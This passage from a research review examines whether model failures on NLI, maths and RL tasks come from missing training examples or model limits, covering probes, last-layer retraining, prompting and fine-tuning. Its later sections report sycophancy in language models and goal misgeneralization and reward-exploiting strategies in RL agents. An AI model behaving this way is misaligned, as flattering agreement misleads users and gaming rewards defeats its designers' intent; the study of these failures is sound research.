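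These figures describe the data, so they do not show how much ability a trained model would lose. They show that the scores respond when relevant examples are removed, which is almost guaranteed when someone deletes every bill about health and then scores the remaining bills on how well they cover it. In a separate experiment, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained Qwen-3-14B to summarise financial reports. Another language model rated the summaries 4.12 out of 5 after training on 4,375 examples selected by GoalCover, compared with 3.77 after training on all 9,216. The selection improved the training set, but the experiment had no control with a random selection of the same size.

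An average score is also a poor way to find rare counterexamples. In the medical dataset, the ability to give drug information scored 0.048 on average, which could mean that about one example in twenty supports it fully or that every example supports it slightly. A model could learn from the data in the first case but probably not in the second, so the number of high-scoring examples is more useful than the mean.

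## What a failed test shows about the model

If a model still fails after researchers have supplied the missing examples, their absence cannot explain the failure. Liu and colleagues attribute such a failure to the model, but continued failure is less informative than recovery. When a model recovers without finding a new shortcut, some setting of its weights can evidently handle the examples. Continued failure shows only that one training procedure with one set of examples did not find suitable weights, and another procedure might still find them.

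### Five causes of the same result

At least five different causes can leave the challenge score flat:

- The architecture cannot express the distinction, so no setting of the weights gives the right answers.
- Pretraining did not supply the feature. The model would have to learn it from the challenge examples alone, and a few hundred may be too few.
- An easier feature hides the right one. The shortcut may outweigh it in the output, or may reduce the training error so far that the model hardly learns it.
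- The dose or the training time was too small.
- The labels are wrong or disputable.

A failed test shows a permanent limit only if the architecture cannot represent what the task requires. If the model failed because it lacked the necessary pretraining, the limit applies only to its current weights, and the same architecture might succeed with more pretraining. If the fine-tuning used too few counterexamples or labeled them wrongly, the test itself was flawed.

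Researchers should check the labels before any training, because even simple sentences can have more than one defensible label. McCoy and colleagues give the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may have helped too, which suggests "neutral", but the premise can also be read as implying that he did not, which suggests "contradiction". HANS therefore combines the two labels. A test that accepted only one could fail a model that understood the sentence. People also misread some constructions that resemble those in HANS. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier experiment answered that Jerry had played the violin. If readers like these supplied the labels, a model that read the sentence correctly would get a lower score.

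### A limit that no data can remove

For some architectures, a proof can replace the experiment. The clearest case is DA, which *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) introduced. Its basic version starts from a fixed list of numbers for each word, wherever the word stands in the sentence. *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018) sets out the calculation, which has four steps. Here aᵢ is a word of the premise, bⱼ is a word of the hypothesis, and F and G are small networks:

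1. Score every pair of words: eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ).
2. Give each premise word a weighted average of the hypothesis words: βᵢ = Σⱼ bⱼ × exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ). Give each hypothesis word a similar average of the premise words, αⱼ.
3. Compare each word with its average: G(aᵢ, βᵢ) and G(bⱼ, αⱼ).
4. Add up the comparisons for each sentence, and choose a label from the two totals.

The premise "The lawyer saw the actor" can be paired with two hypotheses, an exact copy and the swap "The actor saw the lawyer". The score for "lawyer" and "actor" depends only on those two words, so both hypotheses produce the same scores in a different order. The averages in step 2 are sums, which don't depend on the order of their terms, so each word gets the same average and the same comparison in both cases. If the comparisons for the hypothesis words come to 2 for "lawyer", 1 for "saw", 4 for "actor" and 0 for each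 "the", they add up to 7 for both the copy (0 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 4) and the swap (0 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 2).

The final classifier receives identical totals, so it must give both hypotheses the same label. The copy is entailed and the swap is not, so DA always gets exactly one of them right. Fine-tuning on more examples can change which one, but it can't make DA get both right, because this is true for every possible F and G.

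HANS contains a similar case. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", while "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The two premises have the same words and the hypothesis is the same, so DA cannot tell the two pairs apart either.

The proof applies only to distinctions that depend on word order. After augmentation, DA scored 100% on the constituent counterexamples, where the answer depends on particular words such as "if" or "probably". The proof also doesn't cover an extended version of DA that uses a little information about word order within each sentence. No comparable proof exists for ESIM's failure to adapt to misspellings, so any of the other causes could explain it.

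### Follow-up checks

Without a proof, researchers have to eliminate the causes one at a time. Six checks do this, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Train on the target feature alone, with no shortcut in the data that predicts the label. Success rules out an inexpressive architecture and unlearnable labels. It leaves competition from an easier feature as a likely cause.
2. Raise the dose. If the score starts to rise, the first dose was too small. A curve that stays flat rules out a small dose only within the range tested, and the slow recovery on PAWS is a reason to make that range wide.
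3. Train longer, until the model fits the fine-tuning examples. If accuracy on held-out examples is still low, memorisation is a likelier cause than short training.
4. Change the architecture and keep the data fixed. If another model learns from the same examples, the labels and the dose were good enough for at least one learner. If every architecture fails, suspect the examples. The models should have the same pretraining, because otherwise the comparison changes two things at once. McCoy and colleagues could not tell for this reason whether BERT's lead on HANS came from its design or from the amount of text it had seen.
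5. Probe the model's internal representation for the feature, with a control task. A good result makes it less likely that the feature is missing.
6. Retrain only the last layer. Success rules out a missing feature and suggests that the model gave it too little weight.

The first four checks test what a model can learn, and the last two test what it already contains. A failure to transfer from other examples doesn't directly show either. BERT, for example, failed on passives after training on inversions but got them all right after training on passives.

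### Probes and control tasks

When a probe is accurate, the representation may contain the feature, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the probe can do alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag of each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

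selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

One study tested probes on the first layer of ELMo. The tasks included identifying each word's part of speech and finding its grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
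| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical parent | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The three part-of-speech probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any set of tags. On grammatical parents, the large probe did slightly better on random answers than on real ones, so its score of 92.3% is weak evidence about the representation. A smaller hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising, did not.

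To check whether BERT represents subjects, researchers could compare a probe's accuracy on nouns' real roles with its accuracy on a control task that permanently labels each noun "subject" or "object" at random. A probe that did much better on the real roles would have to use more than the identity of the noun.

Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to one is a lookup table, with the most common tag for unknown words. A lookup table can't fully solve tagging in real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the pretrained model with one that had random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. A cautious reading is that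 low selectivity leaves the question open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes the same position.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Even a selective probe does not show that the model can use the feature. An ordinary sentence contains all the information needed to find its subject, so a large enough classifier could learn to find the subject from the raw words. Hewitt and Liang note that, more generally, an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. A feature may also be readable in a middle layer but lost before the output, or present in a form that later layers do not respond to.

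A failed probe can be misleading too. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a method that removes linear traces of a feature, in this case the picture's background, from one layer of an image model during training. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. But the layer still held the information in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe there scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

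### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining partly answers the objection, because it tests whether the model's own kind of output layer can use the feature. In many classifiers, including BERT, this layer scores each label by multiplying each internal feature by a weight and summing the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train the whole model on ordinary data, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest. They train a new last layer on a small held-out set where every combination of label and shortcut is equally common, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

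Accuracy was measured on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which the model is least accurate. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, only 240 of 4,795 training images show a bird against the unexpected background.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | After | Average, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
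| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A balanced set of about 500 images was enough to retrain the last layer on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained the whole network from scratch on that set, accuracy on the worst group was only 35.6%. The model could not have learned to recognise birds from so few images, so the frozen layers must have supplied most of that ability. The argument is weaker for CelebA, where training from scratch on the balanced set reached 77.8%.

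The frozen layers did not need to be trained on counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the first stage of training, so only the new last layer was trained on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

Much of a model's ability on Waterbirds came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without that pretraining, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group only from 6.9% to 53.9%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reached 88.2% by fitting only the last layer of an ImageNet model that had not previously been trained on Waterbirds. Strong results on this dataset therefore show little about what a model learns from the task data.

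Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst group scored 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both models, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Group DRO had mainly improved how the model weighted its features, not the features themselves.

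#### When the easier feature prevents learning

Learning a shortcut does not always leave the right feature intact. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. The lower picture determined the label, but in training the digit always matched the label. Models trained from random weights relied entirely on the top half, so they scored 0% on the worst group.

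When the lower picture was a 7 or a 9, a new last layer could read it with 99% accuracy. General skill with digits could explain much of this, because a new last layer also read the lower digit with 92.5% accuracy in a control model trained only on the top digit. When the lower picture was a car or a truck, the control reached 61.4% and the model trained on the full images did about the same, so the easier feature seems to have kept that model from learning the harder one. When the top half disagreed with the label in just 1% of the training images, a new last layer could read every type of lower picture more accurately than in the control.

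If a shortcut always gives the right answer on the training data, a model may never learn a feature, even if its architecture could support it. A team that can't read a feature from a model after training should therefore check whether the training data ever required it.

#### How far the result extends

The evidence is weaker for language than for images. On MNLI, retraining closed only about half of the initial difference between the worst group and the average, and the balanced set could contain up to about 3,700 sentence pairs. The experiment also tested a shortcut that links negation to contradiction, so the result does not show what BERT knows about subjects and objects.

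Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, last-layer retraining can improve results on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can only reweight the features from the frozen layers, and it may give weight to another shortcut.

A weak result doesn't prove that a feature is missing, either. Image models often recognise objects by texture when people would use shape. Retraining only the last layer on images without their usual textures, which left the existing features unchanged, raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so the architecture could learn to use shape far more than the last layer could with the existing features.

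### Reducing shortcut use without new counterexamples

Two methods from 2026 reduce reliance on a shortcut without adding labelled counterexamples. If either works after inoculation has failed, the model had an ability that inoculation did not bring out.

#### Reliance shaping

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, add a penalty to training whenever the model's output depends on an unwanted feature. They call this reliance shaping. One version uses the loss:

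total loss = task loss + λ × average of (∇s(z) · v)²

Here z is the internal representation, s(z) is the score for a label, v is the direction in which z changes when the unwanted feature changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product ∇s(z) · v measures how much the score changes when z moves slightly in that direction. A model can keep information about the feature without being penalized, as long as its output doesn't depend on that information.

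They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images in which the background always matched the type of bird, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. To find v, they took 64 birds, showed each one on land and on water, and averaged the difference between the two representations, without using the birds' labels. The worst group scored 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with different versions of the penalty on the final representation.

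The model must have learned the difference between waterbirds and landbirds from the training images or from pretraining, because the penalty could not have taught it. The model used that knowledge once it was penalized for relying on the background. But the 128 paired images did show that a bird can appear on either background, which is part of what a counterexample teaches. The method therefore still needs some information, but less than inoculation does.

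When the direction v stayed fixed during reliance shaping, the model gradually encoded the background in another direction that the penalty did not cover, so Fel and colleagues recalculated v every 100 steps. In some versions, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly after training, although the model's output no longer relied on the background. Fel and colleagues also used reliance shaping to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data.

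#### Averaging over edited inputs

The other method, from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), does not change the model's weights. It makes a copy of each input for every value of the shortcut and averages the model's predictions. If the shortcut is a person's gender, the model makes one prediction for a biography written as a man's and another for the same biography written as a woman's.

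The mathematics shows why this can recover a hidden ability. Suppose that, for each label, the shortcut is independent of the relevant content. A model that has learned the training distribution then gives these log-odds for a label:

log-odds = contribution of the relevant content + λ(s)

The term λ(s) depends only on the value s of the shortcut and is unrelated to the penalty strength in reliance shaping. If one gender accounts for 95% of the biographies with one label and 5% of those with the other, λ(s) is about +2.9 or −2.9. If the content of two biographies contributes +1 and −1, and gender points the wrong way in both, their totals are −1.9 and +1.9, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Averaging each biography's predicted probabilities over both genders gives about 0.55 and 0.45, which restores the right order.

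Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with a shortcut of this strength, then reversed the association in the test. In one task the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion. In the other they had to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. The table gives the average AUROC when the models had trained on both the inputs and the labels:

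| Task | Ordinary prediction | Averaged over edits | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupations | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

The averaging rule was the version Matton and colleagues recommend, which chooses between equal weights and weights based on how probable the model finds each edit. With its parameters unchanged, the model that had an AUROC of 0.062 ranked solutions fairly well once the opinion stopped affecting the comparison, so the low score did not show that it was unable to judge them. When the models had trained only on the labels, averaging raised the maths score from 0.077 to 0.676. Balanced training gave 0.791, so in that setting better training data brought out ability that averaging did not.

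These models saw some counterexamples in training because the shortcut was not perfectly reliable. The result shows that they learned from the relevant content, but not that they would have done so if the shortcut had always worked. Averaging also requires a known shortcut that an editor can change without changing anything else. A fixed rule could replace the opinion in the maths task, but Claude Opus had to rewrite the biographies.

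Word overlap would be much harder to edit. To reduce it in a HANS pair, an editor would have to rephrase one sentence without changing who did what to whom. If a language model did the rewriting, some of the improvement might come from the rewriting model's grammatical ability, so the test would need a control for the effect of the rewriting itself.

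## Applying the test to large language models and reinforcement learning agents

BERT learned NLI from MNLI alone, so researchers could search that dataset for counterexamples, count them and remove them. Outsiders cannot do this for a general language model such as GPT-4o. Its developer trained it on an enormous, unpublished collection of text, then trained it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Users rarely fine-tune such a model and instead describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples.

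The test changes in three ways for large language models. Researchers usually can't count the relevant training examples, the training data may already include the challenge set, and researchers can put counterexamples in the prompt as well as in the fine-tuning data.

### Unknown training data

If a general model recovers quickly after inoculation, it can evidently learn what the examples require. But the recovery is weaker evidence that its training data lacked such examples. The data may have included them, but with too little influence on the model, or a later stage of training may have taught the shortcut. A failure to recover is also harder to interpret, because researchers can't check whether pretraining supplied the knowledge the examples build on.

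Even developers who know their data can misread a failure. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued the pretraining of a language model. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.1, while nearly every other score improved. The model was often giving the correct answer and then continuing to write, which spoiled the response and made the problem look like a loss of reasoning ability. The training code had stopped the model from learning to predict the marker that ends a text. When the researchers let it learn the marker, using the same training data, the score rose to 66.4, higher than before the extra pretraining.

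Inoculation could easily have led to the wrong conclusion here. Fine-tuning on a few hundred BBH examples that ended right after the answer would probably have taught the model to stop there, and the recovery in performance would have looked like evidence of a gap in the training data.

In another case, Li and colleagues did trace a weakness to the data. They gave their model 128 attempts at each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The model solved two of the 30 problems from 2025 (6.67%) and none of the 30 from 2026. They sorted the problems by the operations needed to solve them and found that the model failed on particular combinations, such as keeping track of constraints while handling boundary cases. After training on synthetic examples chosen because they used those combinations, the model solved eight problems from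 each year (26.67%). This method starts from the model's errors, whereas GoalCover looks for gaps by scoring the training examples.

### When the test may be in the training data

Public test sets often end up in pretraining text. This contamination can distort findings of both data gaps and model limitations. If a model has seen the challenge set with its answers, its first score may hide a real weakness, and later gains from fine-tuning may come partly from memorized answers. If it has seen only the original test set, its original score is too high, so the performance gap looks larger than it is. That gap may never close, even if the model learns the skill being tested, and this can look like a model limitation.

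Contamination is hard to establish from scores alone. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen 2.5 7B did much better on MNLI than other models of similar size. They suspected that it had been trained on the data, but it might just be better at the task.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* describes more direct checks, in which researchers searched the public pretraining data of an earlier OLMo model for exact 13-word sequences from each test. They found 21% of the MNLI premises they checked, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. In the harder dataset ANLI, they found over 70% of the premises from the first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. The pretraining data therefore contained many of the source texts but few complete test items.

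They then tested whether exposure helped the models handle damaged sentences, such as ones with the nouns deleted. Of 80 comparisons between items with familiar and unfamiliar premises, only seven showed a statistically reliable difference, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

The most reliable solution is to write new test items. For the same study, two language models wrote hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences published after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. Of the resulting pairs, 168 imitated the style of MNLI and 148 avoided its best-known cues, such as negation words in contradictions. The researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7:

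| Test condition | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Above-chance accuracy kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The last row leaves out Grok 4.7. Deleting the nouns leaves words like "not" in place, while keeping only nouns and verbs removes them. All the models did relatively better on MNLI-style pairs when those words remained, and every model tested without them did relatively worse. The models could not have memorised these items, so they must have been using those words as cues. Their scores on the intact pairs show that they could also draw the inferences without the cues, so a model that uses a shortcut may still be able to do the task properly. The new items can't replace HANS because they don't target word overlap.

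#### Correcting for a preferred answer

A prompted model can also score badly because it favours one answer. When the nouns were missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs, compared with 52% when the sentences were intact. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but correcting for the preference raised the figure to 49%.

The correction takes the model's score for each possible answer, subtracts the average score for that answer over all the test items, and picks the answer with the highest result. It doesn't use the test items' labels. Applying it before and after inoculation would help show whether the examples taught the model something about the task or only changed its preferred answer.

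### Counterexamples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a model succeeds this way at a task it had failed, the ability must come from its existing weights together with the information in the prompt. Success after a handful of examples is therefore good evidence that the model had knowledge it wasn't using. A simpler explanation may be that the examples clarified which task the user meant.

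Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, studied this ambiguity in two versions of GPT-3, one of which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples labeled 0 or 1, and two features, such as entailment and word overlap, predicted the labels equally well. The researchers tested the models on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed, so a score of 50% means no preference for either feature.

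On the MNLI pairs, the original GPT-3 followed word overlap 69.5% of the time, while the instruction-trained version followed it 39.2% of the time and followed entailment the rest of the time. The rule each model followed after seeing the same 16 examples therefore depended on its earlier training.

Si and colleagues next replaced half of the examples with counterexamples to the unwanted feature, and compared this with other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the models followed the intended feature, averaged over NLI, question answering and the detection of toxic comments:

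| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Eight counterexamples | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| An instruction describing the feature | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Labels that name the feature's values | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| An explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% |

Counterexamples made up half of the prompt, a far higher share than in most augmentation experiments, yet the original model only reached about 50%. For the instruction-trained version, a plain instruction worked slightly better than eight counterexamples, so some of its errors must have come from uncertainty about the task, which is neither a data gap nor a model limitation. The baseline should therefore include a clear instruction before anyone adds counterexamples.

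A model can also learn a shortcut from its prompt. When eight of the examples in the prompt had labels that followed word overlap instead of entailment, the instruction-trained model's use of overlap rose from 39.2% to 51.9%.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). They used invented facts, so the answers could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

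One dataset had 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington directed a certain film." In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the right name from four. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After it was fine-tuned on the dataset, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

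Fine-tuning had created a new shortcut in which the model always chose a name that had come after a description in training. The correct names had never come after one. The model had the information it needed, and its success with the prompt shows that it could reverse a statement, although the fine-tuning result alone might suggest that it could not.

Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for prompting in three other tests:

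- Reversed comparisons used made-up words. If the model learned that "femp" are more dangerous than "glon", it had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp.
- Syllogisms required it to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".
- A larger set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with invented words in place of the real ones. Prompting helped least when training gave only one fact about a category, and the model did poorly on those questions either way.

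Fine-tuning improved when the researchers prompted the model with the training documents, asked it to write out what followed from them, and added its inferences to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then performed nearly as well as prompting on the celebrity test and often better on the larger set. The original facts already implied everything the model added, so ordinary fine-tuning had failed because of the form of the data, not a lack of information.

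Prompting also fails in some cases. The smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse when the syllogisms from the larger set were in its prompt than after it was fine-tuned on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also substantially lowered the larger model's score with prompting.

Ghosh and colleagues found prompting less reliable than fine-tuning. They taught 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, an artificial language of digit strings generated by a set of rules. They then tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model achieved an AUROC above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, some models exceeded 0.75 while others stayed below 0.6, close to chance. Llama 3.1 8B was in the lowest group, although fine-tuning taught it the language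 almost perfectly.

When the researchers changed some of the rules for the test, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did about equally well, but only on the language closest to the one the model had learned. Prompting had generalised better with Gemini, but Gemini had to draw conclusions from statements in something like English, while these models had to recognise patterns in digits. Gemini had also received instruction training, unlike the 18 models.

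Success with either method shows that the model can use the examples, unless a new shortcut explains the success. Failure with one method is weak evidence of a limit of the model until researchers have tried the other.

### HANS scores of prompted models

HANS shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. These scores cover both labels, so chance is 50%:

| Model | Prompt | HANS |
|---|---|---|
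| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) | No examples | 51.6% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Some examples | 60.0% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | More examples | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | A few examples | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 82% |
| GPT-4o | No examples, diagrams of meaning added | 87% |

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the Megatron-Turing scores. The model's weights stayed the same, so 51.6% was not the limit of its ability. GPT-2, a much smaller model, stayed near 50% however many examples it received. But if the examples share templates with the test, a model could match patterns instead of analysing the sentences.

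Gemma 3 1B scored barely above chance on HANS, even with examples. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that help the model link a word like "what" to the verb it belongs with. Making the output of these heads 1.5 times as strong raised the HANS score to 54.9%. This may mean that the model was not making full use of its syntactic knowledge. However, the gain is under three points, and it could come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often, which can't be ruled out without separate scores for valid and invalid inferences.

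In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt. The model's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model reject more inferences, including valid ones. The higher HANS score was therefore not a sign of better reasoning.

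### Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

One shortcut for solving mathematical word problems is to assume that every number belongs in the calculation. This works on most school exercises. A counterexample adds an irrelevant number, such as Maria's rent in a problem about Lucy's bank balance.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant facts to elementary problems that language models could otherwise solve. Accuracy fell sharply, but it partly recovered when the worked examples in the prompt also contained irrelevant facts, or when the prompt told the model it could ignore them. The models evidently had some ability to filter out such facts but were not using it.

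Other irrelevant facts were harder to overcome. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues used details that seem to call for a calculation. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over several days, and five of them are smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and the errors persisted when the prompt included several solved versions of the same question or examples with similar irrelevant details.

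At least part of this weakness was a data gap, although on the evidence of prompting alone it looks like a model limitation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with a controlled number of distracting facts. Models trained on problems with many distractions did better both on similar problems and on ones unlike those in training. The two studies used different models and problems, so they are hard to compare directly. All three studies tested models that are now old, so their accuracy figures don't describe the best current systems.

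### Sycophancy

The same approach applies to behaviour such as sycophancy, a heuristic in which the model uses the user's opinion in place of the correct answer. Training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied versions of Google's PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. The models could recognise plainly incorrect sums, but often agreed with them if the user did. They had the relevant knowledge, so the failure lay in how they used it.

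The researchers turned public language datasets into true or false claims and added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, so the user's opinion carried no information about the right answer. They also removed claims that a model could not judge correctly without the opinion. The model would learn little from such claims because it could not connect their labels to whether they were true. Requiring that the model can judge each claim without the opinion also makes a generalisation test fair.

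After a short round of fine-tuning, the models repeated the user's view roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less often on new questions. Those questions were matters of opinion with no correct answer, so the improvement carried over to a different type of prompt. The larger models also stopped endorsing the wrong sums, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did not. That could be a limit of small models, or this one may have needed different data.

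The change was modest, so the recovery was only partial. Later work supports the view that sycophantic models often have the knowledge to give better answers than they do. When Matton and colleagues averaged their models' predictions over different user opinions, the models judged maths solutions far better without further training.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A shortcut it learns can become its goal, so that it pursues something that accompanied the reward in training but is not what the designer wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied such failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

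Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward throughout training. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so it had kept its abilities but was using them for the wrong goal.

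The researchers then trained agents with the coin at a random position in a small share of levels, which served as counterexamples to the rule of going right. With the coin moved in only 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. The architecture and training method could evidently produce an agent that seeks the coin, so the original failure was largely due to a gap in the training data.

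This does not show exactly what the new agents were seeking. An agent could learn to collect a coin when it sees one and otherwise run to the right, which would work in nearly every level. An agent that only runs to the right may also hit a misplaced coin by accident. A stricter test would put the coin where the agent must turn back or leave its usual route, and include levels with other objects that look like coins.

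Counterexamples also work differently in reinforcement learning. A labelled sentence gives a language model the right answer, but a level with a moved coin teaches an agent only if its own actions lead to a different reward. An agent that never reaches the coin may learn little from the level. The same problem affected the physics experiments with Qwen3-8B, where reinforcement learning usually needed a few worked examples to get started. So when an agent fails to recover, researchers should check whether it ever received the reward for the right behaviour.

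### Reinforcement learning and extractable features

The share of counterexamples an agent needs depends on the features involved. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the main design of Lovering and colleagues with rewards in place of labels. It measured how easily GPT-2 could extract each feature, again by description length.

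GPT-2 had to continue a film review. It received a reward for positive text if the prompt contained the valid feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The valid feature was a rating above six, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. At first the two always occurred together. The researchers then increased the share of prompts that contained the shortcut without the valid feature.

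Without any counterexamples, the model earned more on prompts that separated the two features if the valid one was relatively easy to extract. As the valid feature became harder to extract, the model needed more counterexamples to earn a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut:

| Task | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| Easiest valid features | None |
| "Film" or "movie" | 1% |
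| Rating above six | 5% |
| Amount of blank space | 50% |

A 2% dose of counterexamples made a large difference in CoinRun but would have been too small for two of these tasks. In reinforcement learning, then, failure at one dose is no better evidence of a limit in the model than it is in ordinary fine-tuning.

High rewards on these counterexamples did not always mean that the model had learned the valid feature. In most tasks, adding more counterexamples did not reliably help the model on prompts that had the valid feature without the shortcut. The rating task was an exception, perhaps because both of its features were particular words in fixed positions.

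In the blank-space task, a large share of counterexamples even made the model worse on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned to always write negative text. When counterexamples make up half of the training prompts, only a quarter of all prompts contain the valid feature, so this strategy is right three times out of four. It would earn full reward on the counterexamples while ignoring the prompt, so an agent needs to be tested on situations that call for each possible behaviour.
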